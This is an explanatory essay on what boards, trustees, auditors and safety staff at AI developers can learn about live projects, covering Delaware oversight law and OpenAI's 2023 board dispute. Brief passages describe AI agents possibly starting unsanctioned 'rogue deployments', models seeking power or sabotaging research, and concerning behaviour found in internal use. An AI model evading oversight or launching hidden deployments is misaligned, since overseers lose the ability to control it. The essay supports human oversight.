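# What boards and safety staff are entitled to know inside AI developers

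## Who oversees an AI developer from inside, and what an information right is

Inside the companies that build advanced AI models, directors, committees, trustees, safety staff and auditors are responsible for checking what management does, and some of them have the power to stop it. Regulators, courts and journalists also watch these companies, but from outside. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both set up unusual structures for this internal oversight.

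An information right is an overseer's entitlement to learn something about an AI developer's work. It may be legally enforceable or only promised by the company. Some information rights rest on a reporting duty, which requires management or staff to send information without waiting for a request. Others are inspection rights, which let the overseer demand access to records, systems or people. Live projects are the hardest to learn about in time. A live project is any ongoing research, training, testing or internal use of a model, whether or not the company plans a release.

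### The overseers and what they can decide

The board of directors has the most power. It sets the company's priorities, is responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive. Boards delegate detailed work to committees. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, The Standard's account of the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. OpenAI's counterpart is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require reports from management.

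By the end of 2025, few developers had written anything comparable into their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on testing models for dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared 12 of them and found board-level risk oversight at only three companies. Nine scored 10% or lower on that criterion. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a board may do more or less in practice. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic got 25%, partly because it lacked the kind of committee it now has.

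Some developers have another body above the board. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent that governs the business. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Acting through the board is slow, because the trustees have to learn of a problem and change the board before the new directors can act. Trustees therefore need to hear of problems early, but they are further from the work than any other internal overseer.

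An observer may attend board meetings and read the board papers but has no vote. They can also ask questions and, where confidentiality terms allow, report what they learn to whoever appointed them.

Safety teams, the staff who assess or reduce the risks of the company's models, often know a great deal but may have formal power only to make recommendations. Whether they can delay anything depends on the company's safety framework and the executives they report to.

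*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the standard scheme for managing risk inside a company, the Three Lines Model. The people who build and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, support and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board. The head of audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimates of risk. Schuett found no sign that the leading developers had an internal audit function, and warned that management can capture one even where it exists.

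### Why they depend on management

Most of these overseers learn about the company's work second-hand. Management runs the projects, writes the board's papers and largely decides what the board discusses. Non-executive directors work part-time, and executives may tell them, as Schuett puts it, what they think the board wants to hear. According to a Hoover Institution paper on AI and boards, this arrangement is ordinary, directors may rely on management's information when there are no red flags, and the resulting gap in knowledge can be severe. But red flags often have to reach directors through management too.

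*Using AI in the Boardroom*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that directors use AI tools to check management's account against market data and public disclosures. That may work for sales or costs, but there is little public data about an unreleased model.

In the model in Ferreira and Li's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), a chief executive shares information with directors partly to get useful advice in return. An AI system that advises the chief executive privately weakens that motive. Firms respond by making their boards less independent, which restores the flow of information but weakens monitoring. The result is theoretical and concerns companies that use AI, whether or not they build it. Still, it shows the problem with leaving disclosure to the chief executive's goodwill, since the directors most likely to object may be told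 the least. An information right entitles directors to information even when the chief executive expects them to object.

Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017), in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, argue that the information gap is what makes non-executive directors effective. An outsider may well ask better questions than someone who works on the details. But directors have to know that there is something to ask about, so the argument does not apply to a training run that nobody has mentioned to the board.

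### Five kinds of right

Information rights differ in what triggers them, what they cover, when the information arrives, who is able to withhold it, and what happens if someone does. A right that looks generous in one of these respects can fail in another.

Scheduled reports are due on fixed dates, so news can wait a full reporting period before it reaches the reader. They cover what the template lists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests items for a useful template, including the tasks that internal models perform, how long they run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. It also suggests fresh benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. These proposals concern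 disclosure to regulators and the public, but a board could ask for the same information. Whoever drafts the report can withhold something by leaving it out. An omission is much harder to notice than a missing report, so any penalty for it is rarely applied.

Notice before an action is meant to arrive while the overseer can still prevent something. It is triggered by an event, such as the start of a large training run, and usually covers little beyond that event. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on who decides whether the event has occurred. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds this weakness in public law, where the California and New York statutes on advanced AI leave the word "extensively" undefined when they address internal use, and European rules let developers judge which changes to a model are "material". A company's own rules can have the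 same weakness if the manager who wants to start a run also decides whether it is big enough to count. A rule that work must stop until notice has gone out is far more useful than one that leads to a reprimand after a breach.

A right to attend meetings applies only when someone calls one. It covers the papers and the discussion, and its holder learns of a matter only when the agenda reaches it. Whoever sets the agenda can withhold a matter by settling it elsewhere, in a smaller group or by private message. If an observer is shut out of a meeting, the minutes may record it and the observer may have a breach to complain of, but there may be no breach if the real decision happened the day before.

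Inspection on demand has the widest reach, and the overseer pulls the trigger. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that professional standards expect auditors to have unrestricted access to records, systems and people. They sort the material into four types:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
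- procedural, such as system documentation and written procedures
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, test results and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)

An auditor with only the first two can confirm that a control exists on paper and makes sense, but cannot tell whether it works. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that people were not following documented procedures.

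Developers usually cite security when they refuse an inspection. This reason is often sound, since a thief with the weights has the model, but it is also convenient. Gomez and colleagues recommend supervised "clean rooms" and time-limited sessions instead of outright refusal, and say that auditors who still lack technical access should state openly that they can offer only limited assurance. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and the normal cycle for high-risk areas is a year. Major models were coming out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would catch about one in three while it was new.

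A developer that cuts off an overseer's access commits a breach only if the overseer had a right to that access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their most capable internal models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies took part voluntarily, so any of them could have ended METR's access without breaching an obligation. Each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact that information. METR also admits dropping some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

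Staff channels to the board work differently because they depend on an employee deciding to speak. They cover whatever that employee knows, and the employee can use them at any time. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to dismiss the engineer. An employee may be too afraid to speak, or a manager who has to pass the warning on may block it. Schuett therefore proposes internal audit as the contact point. A breach usually means that someone retaliated against the employee or held back the warning, and the remedy depends on employment and whistleblower law.

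### What a release date leaves out

Many checks on AI developers begin when a company prepares to release a model. That timing makes sense for a car or a toy, where the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists dangers that arise earlier. Thieves can steal a model that nobody outside the company has used, employees can misuse it, and a model acting on goals its makers did not intend could sabotage research from within, possibly even during training. Training is also hard to undo, because a company that withdraws a product still has to guard the model's weights.

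Internal deployment is the company's own use of a model, often before any release or without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers will use the most advanced systems internally first. Kwon and Casper explain that outsiders struggle to see this stage because an internal model doesn't generate the user reports, independent tests and press coverage that a released one does. It may also run with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems, and it can change continuously, without version numbers that a reporting rule could refer to. Directors and trustees are better placed than regulators because they can talk to staff, but they too lack the public signals.

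METR concluded that in early 2026, AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" that would run without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that could survive serious efforts to shut them down.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems available only within the company. Charnock and colleagues include any model the developer uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The second definition is safer for an overseer because, under the first, reports on internal deployment would stop covering a model that helps train its successor as soon as that model went on sale.

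### One project, seen through each right

A hypothetical developer begins a training run on 1 March. Its staff start using the model on 1 April, and management proposes it for release in June. The board's first meeting during the project is on 15 April.

| Right | Earliest date it reveals the project | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a training run | Before 1 March | The rule covers a run of this size |
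| Staff channel | 1 March or earlier | Someone who knows decides to speak |
| Inspection on demand | 1 March or earlier | Someone knows to ask |
| Monthly report | 31 March | The template includes live projects |
| Notice before internal deployment | By 31 March | Management counts the April use as deployment |
| Attendance at board meetings | 15 April | Management puts the project on the agenda |
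| Release review | June | The company decides to seek a release |

The dates matter because overseers have fewer choices the later they are told. Before 1 March they can question whether the run should happen. On 31 March they have one day to set conditions on internal use. By June the company has been using the model internally for two months or more, and the remaining decision is whether to sell it.

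Unlike the other rights in the table, an inspection right could inform an overseer first or not at all. An overseer can improve the odds with a standing request for a list of every training run and every model in internal use, which requires no prior suspicion. This in effect turns the inspection right into a scheduled report, and the overseer depends on whoever compiles the list, as with any such report.

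A real case, Claude Mythos Preview, followed a similar timeline. Anthropic let its staff use an early version from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first the company had held before widespread internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model was published six weeks later, on 7 April, and the company gave access only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A right triggered by general release would therefore not have applied. An overseer entitled to notice before internal deployment would have received it in February, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Without a right to further information, the overseer would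 have learned that the model had passed its review but not how it behaved afterwards.

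## What company law lets directors demand to know

Most of the leading American AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets the minimum their directors can demand to know. The main cases concern hotels, banks, ice cream and aircraft. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. Applying the rules to a training run therefore takes some guesswork.

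### The right to examine records

Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code lets any director examine the company's books and other records for a purpose reasonably related to serving on the board. Each director holds this right individually, so a lone dissenter can use it. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, to order the inspection, and the court can attach conditions. The company has the burden of proving that the director's purpose is improper.

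Shareholders have a much narrower right, which the state rewrote in 2025. They must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity". Normally they can get only formal documents, such as the charter, board minutes, papers given to the board for its decisions and annual accounts. To get anything more, they generally need to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. These restrictions don't apply to a director who wants last week's safety test results.

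Section 220(d) covers records. It does not mention interviewing staff or testing a model, and its wording does not oblige a company to write a document that doesn't exist. A director can ask for a list of current training runs if there is one. Directors also have to be reasonably specific. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes from a 2016 case, *Chammas v. NavLink*, that they should ask for what they need and not for "all communications", which can include routine daily exchanges. This is hard for a director who suspects that a project exists but doesn't know its name.

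The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) illustrates how strong the right is and how late it can take effect. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder, which announced in March 2013 that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. According to the ruling, the other directors then worked on a refinancing in secret. When Kalisman asked for information, he was told that nothing was under way. On Friday 29 March the company emailed him eleven documents, totaling 385 pages, for a board meeting the next day. The board approved the deal over his objection.

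Kalisman sued, and the court granted him access to most of what he wanted to see. It described a director's right to information as "essentially unfettered in nature" and held that a company cannot choose which directors get which information. This applies even to legal advice given to the board, because the directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers. The company could not refuse merely because it feared that Kalisman would misuse the material, although concrete evidence that he planned to do so might have changed the result. In an earlier case, the court had found that a director had an improper purpose because he represented an investor who wanted to sell its shares and he would earn a percentage of the price.

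According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Information Rights of Conflicted Directors*, a director can lose access to privileged legal material in three situations, which a later ruling about the broadcaster CBS repeated. The director may have agreed to the limit in advance, the board may have openly formed a committee that excludes the director, or the director and the company may have become such clear opponents that the director can no longer expect the board's lawyers to act for both. The Morgans directors could rely on these exceptions only from 30 March, when they first acted openly, because the court would not reward them for misleading Kalisman before that.

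All three exceptions concern legal advice, so an AI developer that wanted to keep test results from a director would need a different argument. A court might impose conditions for security reasons, such as requiring the director to read the results on the premises, but section 220(d) does not list security as a ground for refusal. The exception for committees is more likely to cause trouble, because a board could openly give a sensitive project to a few directors with their own lawyers, and *Kalisman* left open how much such a committee must tell the other directors.

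The court ruled 18 days after the board had voted. Kalisman had asked a sensible question in time but received a false answer, and a right to see records does little to protect directors from false answers. OpenAI's directors also complained in 2023 that their chief executive had not been candid with them.

### Why directors may take management's word

Directors have the right to investigate, but the law rarely penalises them for not using it. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the experts were chosen with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes that the matter is within their competence.

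Some rule like this is necessary because part-time directors cannot rerun a developer's safety tests. But it protects a director who accepts a one-page assurance from the chief executive as much as one who spends a week reading test logs, provided both act in good faith. A director who knows the assurance is false is not protected.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on company records and on reports from people, so it is unclear whether it also covers reports that AI systems produce. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that public companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and detect anomalies. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that AI is used to filter internal complaints. At an AI developer, those complaints might be about the same model that filters them. A director who relies on an AI summary would be safer if an officer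 had checked it and taken responsibility for it.

### The oversight duty, from *Caremark* to McDonald's

Directors can breach their oversight duty by never asking questions. The duty requires boards to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to act on its warnings. Delaware's courts were slow to recognize this duty. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect.

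The modern duty comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark was a health care company facing indictments over payments to doctors, and its shareholders claimed that the directors should have known. The court thought the claim very weak and approved a modest settlement. But it wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system that brings important matters to the board in time. The system's level of detail is a business judgment. The court accepted that even a well-designed system will sometimes miss things, and that directors may be misled.

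The Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) set the test that plaintiffs still have to meet. They must show either that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the directors must have known they were failing in their duty. The case arose after AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees had not reported suspicious transactions. AmSouth had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year and a board committee that reviewed the compliance programme every quarter. That was enough for the directors to win, even though employees may not have told them about the problems.

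The court in *Stone* also classed a knowing failure of oversight as disloyalty, which is more serious than carelessness. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, as AmSouth's did, but not for disloyalty.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court was stricter about "mission critical" risks, meaning those central to what the company does. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products were linked to three deaths from listeria. The American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* reports that management had test results showing listeria in some plants, but the minutes recorded no board discussion of them. Management reported to the board on operations but, as JD Supra explains, decided for itself whether those reports would cover food safety, and the court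 held that this was not good enough for a mission-critical risk. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that the directors also could not defend themselves by pointing to nominal compliance with food regulations, because this does not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two fatal crashes of one of its aircraft. According to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and did not act after the first crash in 2018. The judge let most claims against the directors go ahead but, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* records, dismissed those against the officers.

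In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, within the areas they run. An officer who sees a serious warning sign there must address it or report it upward. This may be the most useful rule for a board that depends on management for its information, because it puts the duty to report on the person who knows about the problem. It is also the least settled rule, and Oxford Law Blogs describes the extension to officers as still debated.

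### Why these claims usually fail

The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders who want to bring the claim themselves have to show that the board cannot judge the matter impartially, for example because most of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability. They have to show this with specific facts, before the lawsuit gives them access to the company's internal documents. Then they have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith by knowingly failing in their duty, which a disaster alone does not prove, and that the company suffered a loss as a result.

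The court in *Caremark* called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. It thought the difficulty was probably good for shareholders, because qualified people would otherwise be less willing to serve as directors. The rulings in *Marchand* and the Boeing case only allowed the claims to continue, without finding that any director had breached a duty. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company, according to a post by Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

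Missing records can help a plaintiff. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes that the judge was willing to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was absent from the documents Boeing produced. Shareholders can still demand minutes and board papers after the 2025 changes, and if these don't mention safety, they are good evidence that the board never discussed it. They are much less useful for discovering a project that nobody told the board about.

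### Is model safety mission critical?

Courts would probably treat AI as mission critical at a company whose main product is an AI model. Mondaq's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* expects them to do so where AI is integral to a company's core products, as it clearly is at a model developer. But according to the Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, the courts have given no clear test for what counts as mission critical, and the most likely candidates include breaches of laws that govern the core business.

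This leaves a gap for dangers that are legal. Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, describes a 2009 case in which Citigroup's shareholders accused its directors of failing to monitor business risk, rather than misconduct or lawbreaking by employees, and lost. New state AI safety laws make some failures by developers unlawful, which would help a plaintiff. But if a company runs a dangerous model internally without breaking any law, a court might well treat that as a business risk the board was free to take. And because the duty protects the company, harm to the public counts only if it also harms the company.

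### What reporting system would satisfy a court?

*Marchand* and the Boeing case suggest that a committee or the full board should be responsible for model safety and discuss it on a regular schedule. They also suggest requiring management to report serious findings and recording in the minutes what directors did about them. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that directors need a view of AI risk across the whole company, so a patchwork of checks at the operating level would not be enough.

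That is a fairly low bar, and because it barely addresses how quickly directors must be told, a board can meet it and still get information too late to affect a decision. AmSouth's directors won with annual briefings and quarterly reviews. On the same schedule, a developer's board could wait three months to hear about a new internal model. A quarterly review could have missed all six weeks of internal use that preceded the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

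### Does the duty reach a project the board has never heard of?

Suppose a research team trains a model with dangerous capabilities and the chief executive keeps it off the board's agenda. If the board never tried to set up a system for reporting safety matters, its ignorance is a poor defence, because failing to try is itself the breach. If it had a reasonable system and the chief executive evaded it, the directors are very likely not liable, because *Caremark* lets them assume that staff are honest "absent grounds to suspect deception". The chief executive may have breached an officer's duty under the McDonald's ruling, but nobody can sue until someone discovers the project.

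A credible warning from an employee is a red flag, and a director who deliberately ignores it risks liability for bad faith. The director now knows which project's records to ask for, so the sensible response is to request them under section 220(d). The duty therefore does apply to a hidden project, but mostly after someone has revealed it. Before that, it requires only a good-faith attempt to build a system that might reveal the project.

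### A compulsory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want state law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are experts in the field. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding management to the framework. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could keep a public list of willing candidates. They argue that the unusual structures companies have designed for themselves are not working, and cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024.

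Fan and Nguyen model their committee on the audit, pay and nominating committees at public companies. The federal regulation they cite is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because much of it only requires companies to disclose whether they have these committees and how they work. Fan and Nguyen concede that a compulsory committee would cost startups money they need for building models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify it.

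Finding independent experts would be a bigger problem than cost, because AI safety is a small field and many of its experts have worked for, advised or taken funding from the companies they would oversee. Fan and Nguyen themselves say that everyone knows of each other in the venture capital world, which would supply the list. A Delaware requirement might also push some companies to incorporate in another state, and a rule for startups would not cover Google or Meta.

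A committee also needs information to review. The proposal gives it audits and access to inside and outside experts, which is more than many boards have, but does not explicitly require management to report live projects. Without that requirement, the committee could, like Blue Bell's board, hear about safety only when managers chose to mention it. Meanwhile, the directors would be harder to sue because they could point to the committee as their reporting system, much as AmSouth's directors pointed to theirs. The committee would be more useful if the same law required management to notify it of every large training run and every new internal model.

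### Overseers with no rights under company law

Section 220 gives inspection rights to directors and shareholders. Board observers are neither, so they see only the papers their contract entitles them to, and the parties can agree to exclude any papers from it.

Trustees are in much the same position, even if they can elect most of the board. A trust that owns shares can use the shareholder's right, but that mainly covers minutes and board papers. It could also try to learn more through the directors it elects. *Kalisman* states that when a director acts as a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) argues that this conflicts with a 1993 decision of the same court. The shareholder's entitlement also depends on everyone understanding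 that the director represents that shareholder, which may not be true of directors whom a trust elects to serve the whole company. Trustees would be unwise to rely on it when they could have a right to information written into the company's agreements.

Safety staff have the weakest position. Company law gives them no right to see another team's project or to speak to the board, and the duty in the McDonald's case falls on officers. A board can change this for its head of safety by making that person an officer, because the Delaware Code lets it create officers and define their duties by resolution. Other safety staff depend on company policy, their contracts and whistleblower laws.

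## What OpenAI's first board was not told, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled both. They could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits humanity. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman. Their statement, which Fan and Nguyen quote, said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

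Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, believed when she joined that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) account of her testimony. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that by 2023 the directors had little confidence that the information they received was good enough to base decisions on. They had the right to demand records, but it was little help with a launch they hadn't heard about.

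The board's power to dismiss Altman was also weaker than it looked. In November 2023, three of its six members were executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, needed a fourth vote from one of the executives. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He thought it became feasible only after a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

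Much of the public evidence about what the directors knew comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its biggest early backer, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission to enrich themselves. Nearly every witness had some stake in the dispute.

| Witness | Role | Evidence | Reason for caution |
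|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director, 2021–2023 | Podcast, May 2024; sworn video, played 6 May 2026 | Voted to dismiss Altman and lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Director, 2018–2023 | Sworn video, played 7 May 2026 | Voted to dismiss Altman and lost her seat |
| Shivon Zilis | Director until 2023 | In court, 6 May 2026 | Close personal and business ties to Musk |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Sworn video, played 6 May 2026 | Supplied evidence against Altman, then wanted him back |
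| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Deposition, October 2025; in court, 11 May 2026 | Changed sides; still had a financial interest in OpenAI in 2025 |
| Rosie Campbell | Safety staff, 2021–2024 | In court, 7 May 2026 | Had joined a court filing in the case |
| David Schizer | Expert on nonprofit governance | In court, 7 May 2026 | Musk's side paid him |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | In court, 12 May 2026 | Defendant |

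### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2024, Toner complained about the launch in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. She was not under oath. She said that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

She repeated this under oath in the deposition that the jury watched two years later. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* treats it as her most vivid example of a wider pattern of secrecy. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, add that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

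Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without any communication to directors. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. Her testimony is weak evidence on its own. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. OpenAI's lawyers portrayed her as Musk's ally inside the company and highlighted contradictions in her evidence, according to California Insider's *Musk companion, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial* (2026). But her account of the launch agrees with Toner's, and TechCrunch also lists the launch among the things Altman failed to tell the board.

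It is less clear whether the directors should have expected to be told about ChatGPT's release. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Sam Altman's dismissal, replied to Toner in The Economist in 2024. They pointed out that ChatGPT was released as a research project and that developers had been able to use the model behind it for months. On this view, OpenAI had added a chat interface to an existing product, and few people there expected it to become famous.

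That is a reasonable excuse for not asking the board's permission, but a weaker one for not sending the directors a short email. It also shows that a board told only about what management considers important will miss whatever management underestimates. A rule requiring notice of every public launch would have covered ChatGPT without anyone having to predict its success.

### The Startup Fund and other outside interests

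Toner also said on the podcast that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Sworn testimony supports this claim less strongly than the one about ChatGPT. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified about the directors' general worry that Altman was not disclosing potential conflicts of interest.

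OpenAI says that the fund was in Altman's name only as a temporary arrangement and that he had no financial interest in it. Both accounts can be true, because a person can legally own a fund without being entitled to its profits. But it was the directors' job to decide whether the arrangement was harmless, and they couldn't do that without knowing about it.

Some interests were easier to see. Zilis testified about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Robertson and colleagues report that she objected partly because Helion had no official product yet, so the deal looked like a large bet on speculative technology. A board can debate such a deal if it knows who has invested in the companies involved.

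Altman has often said that he has no direct equity stake in OpenAI. At the trial he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). A director who asks only about direct holdings could get a true answer and not learn about the indirect one.

### What Altman said about safety reviews

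Toner's most serious charge on the podcast was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell whether the processes worked or needed to change. The main process was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed models before release. It was separate from the board of directors.

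The most specific sworn evidence comes from Murati, but it concerns what Altman told her, not what he told the directors. She testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

A memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors in 2023 contains what appears to be the same allegation, about a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but it does not independently corroborate it. Sutskever said in his deposition that the screenshots for this part of the memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to, though in 2023 he had thought he knew Altman's position second-hand.

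Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than either of them and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, and that failing to give directors complete and reliable information was also unacceptable. The Mendocino Voice reports that Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and that OpenAI's lawyer attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer said he didn't need that knowledge to explain a nonprofit board's responsibilities, which seems right. But his evidence is about what directors should tolerate, so it doesn't help to establish what Altman did.

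If Murati's account is accurate, even she, a senior executive who worked with Altman, got a false answer about whether a review was required. Part-time directors had much less chance of spotting the mistake, and may not have realized how poor their position was. Even a truthful report that a model had passed might have meant little in the early days, since Toner testified that the safety panel's methods only became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

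### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the DSB had approved it. *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* recounts that Microsoft at first denied this and later reversed itself. Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the incident that Microsoft had deployed a version of the model through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Because Microsoft reversed its denial, the missed review is better established than the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo.

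It is much less clear when the directors learned about the test, and from whom. Because Microsoft ran it, someone at OpenAI had to find out and then decide that the nonprofit's directors ought to know. TechCrunch calls the release one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

Campbell testified that the model itself posed no great risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow the safety process when the technology became more powerful. Her argument is fair even if nobody in India was harmed, but it makes the episode evidence of a broken process rather than a near-disaster.

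Campbell was not neutral. Fortune (2025) names her among 12 former employees who asked to file a brief in the case. They did not necessarily hope to gain from it. Another of the 12 told the magazine that a win for Musk could cost him a large part of his savings, which were in OpenAI shares.

### From private warnings to the dismissal

The dismissal grew out of private conversations that began, Toner testified, when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever says he had not dealt with her or McCauley often that year until then. McCauley's list of the board's worries included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports her view that Altman's conduct had affected the wider culture. Directors were hearing that other people had begun to copy it. If so, the board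 could not count on getting the truth simply by asking someone other than Altman.

Relations got worse in October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Toner said in 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. According to TechCrunch, he falsely told one director that McCauley wanted Toner removed. The disagreement over the paper was genuine. Sutskever testified that he found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, that he discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and that he supported the idea at least once. But falsely reporting one director's views to another is particularly damaging when directors have to pool what each has heard.

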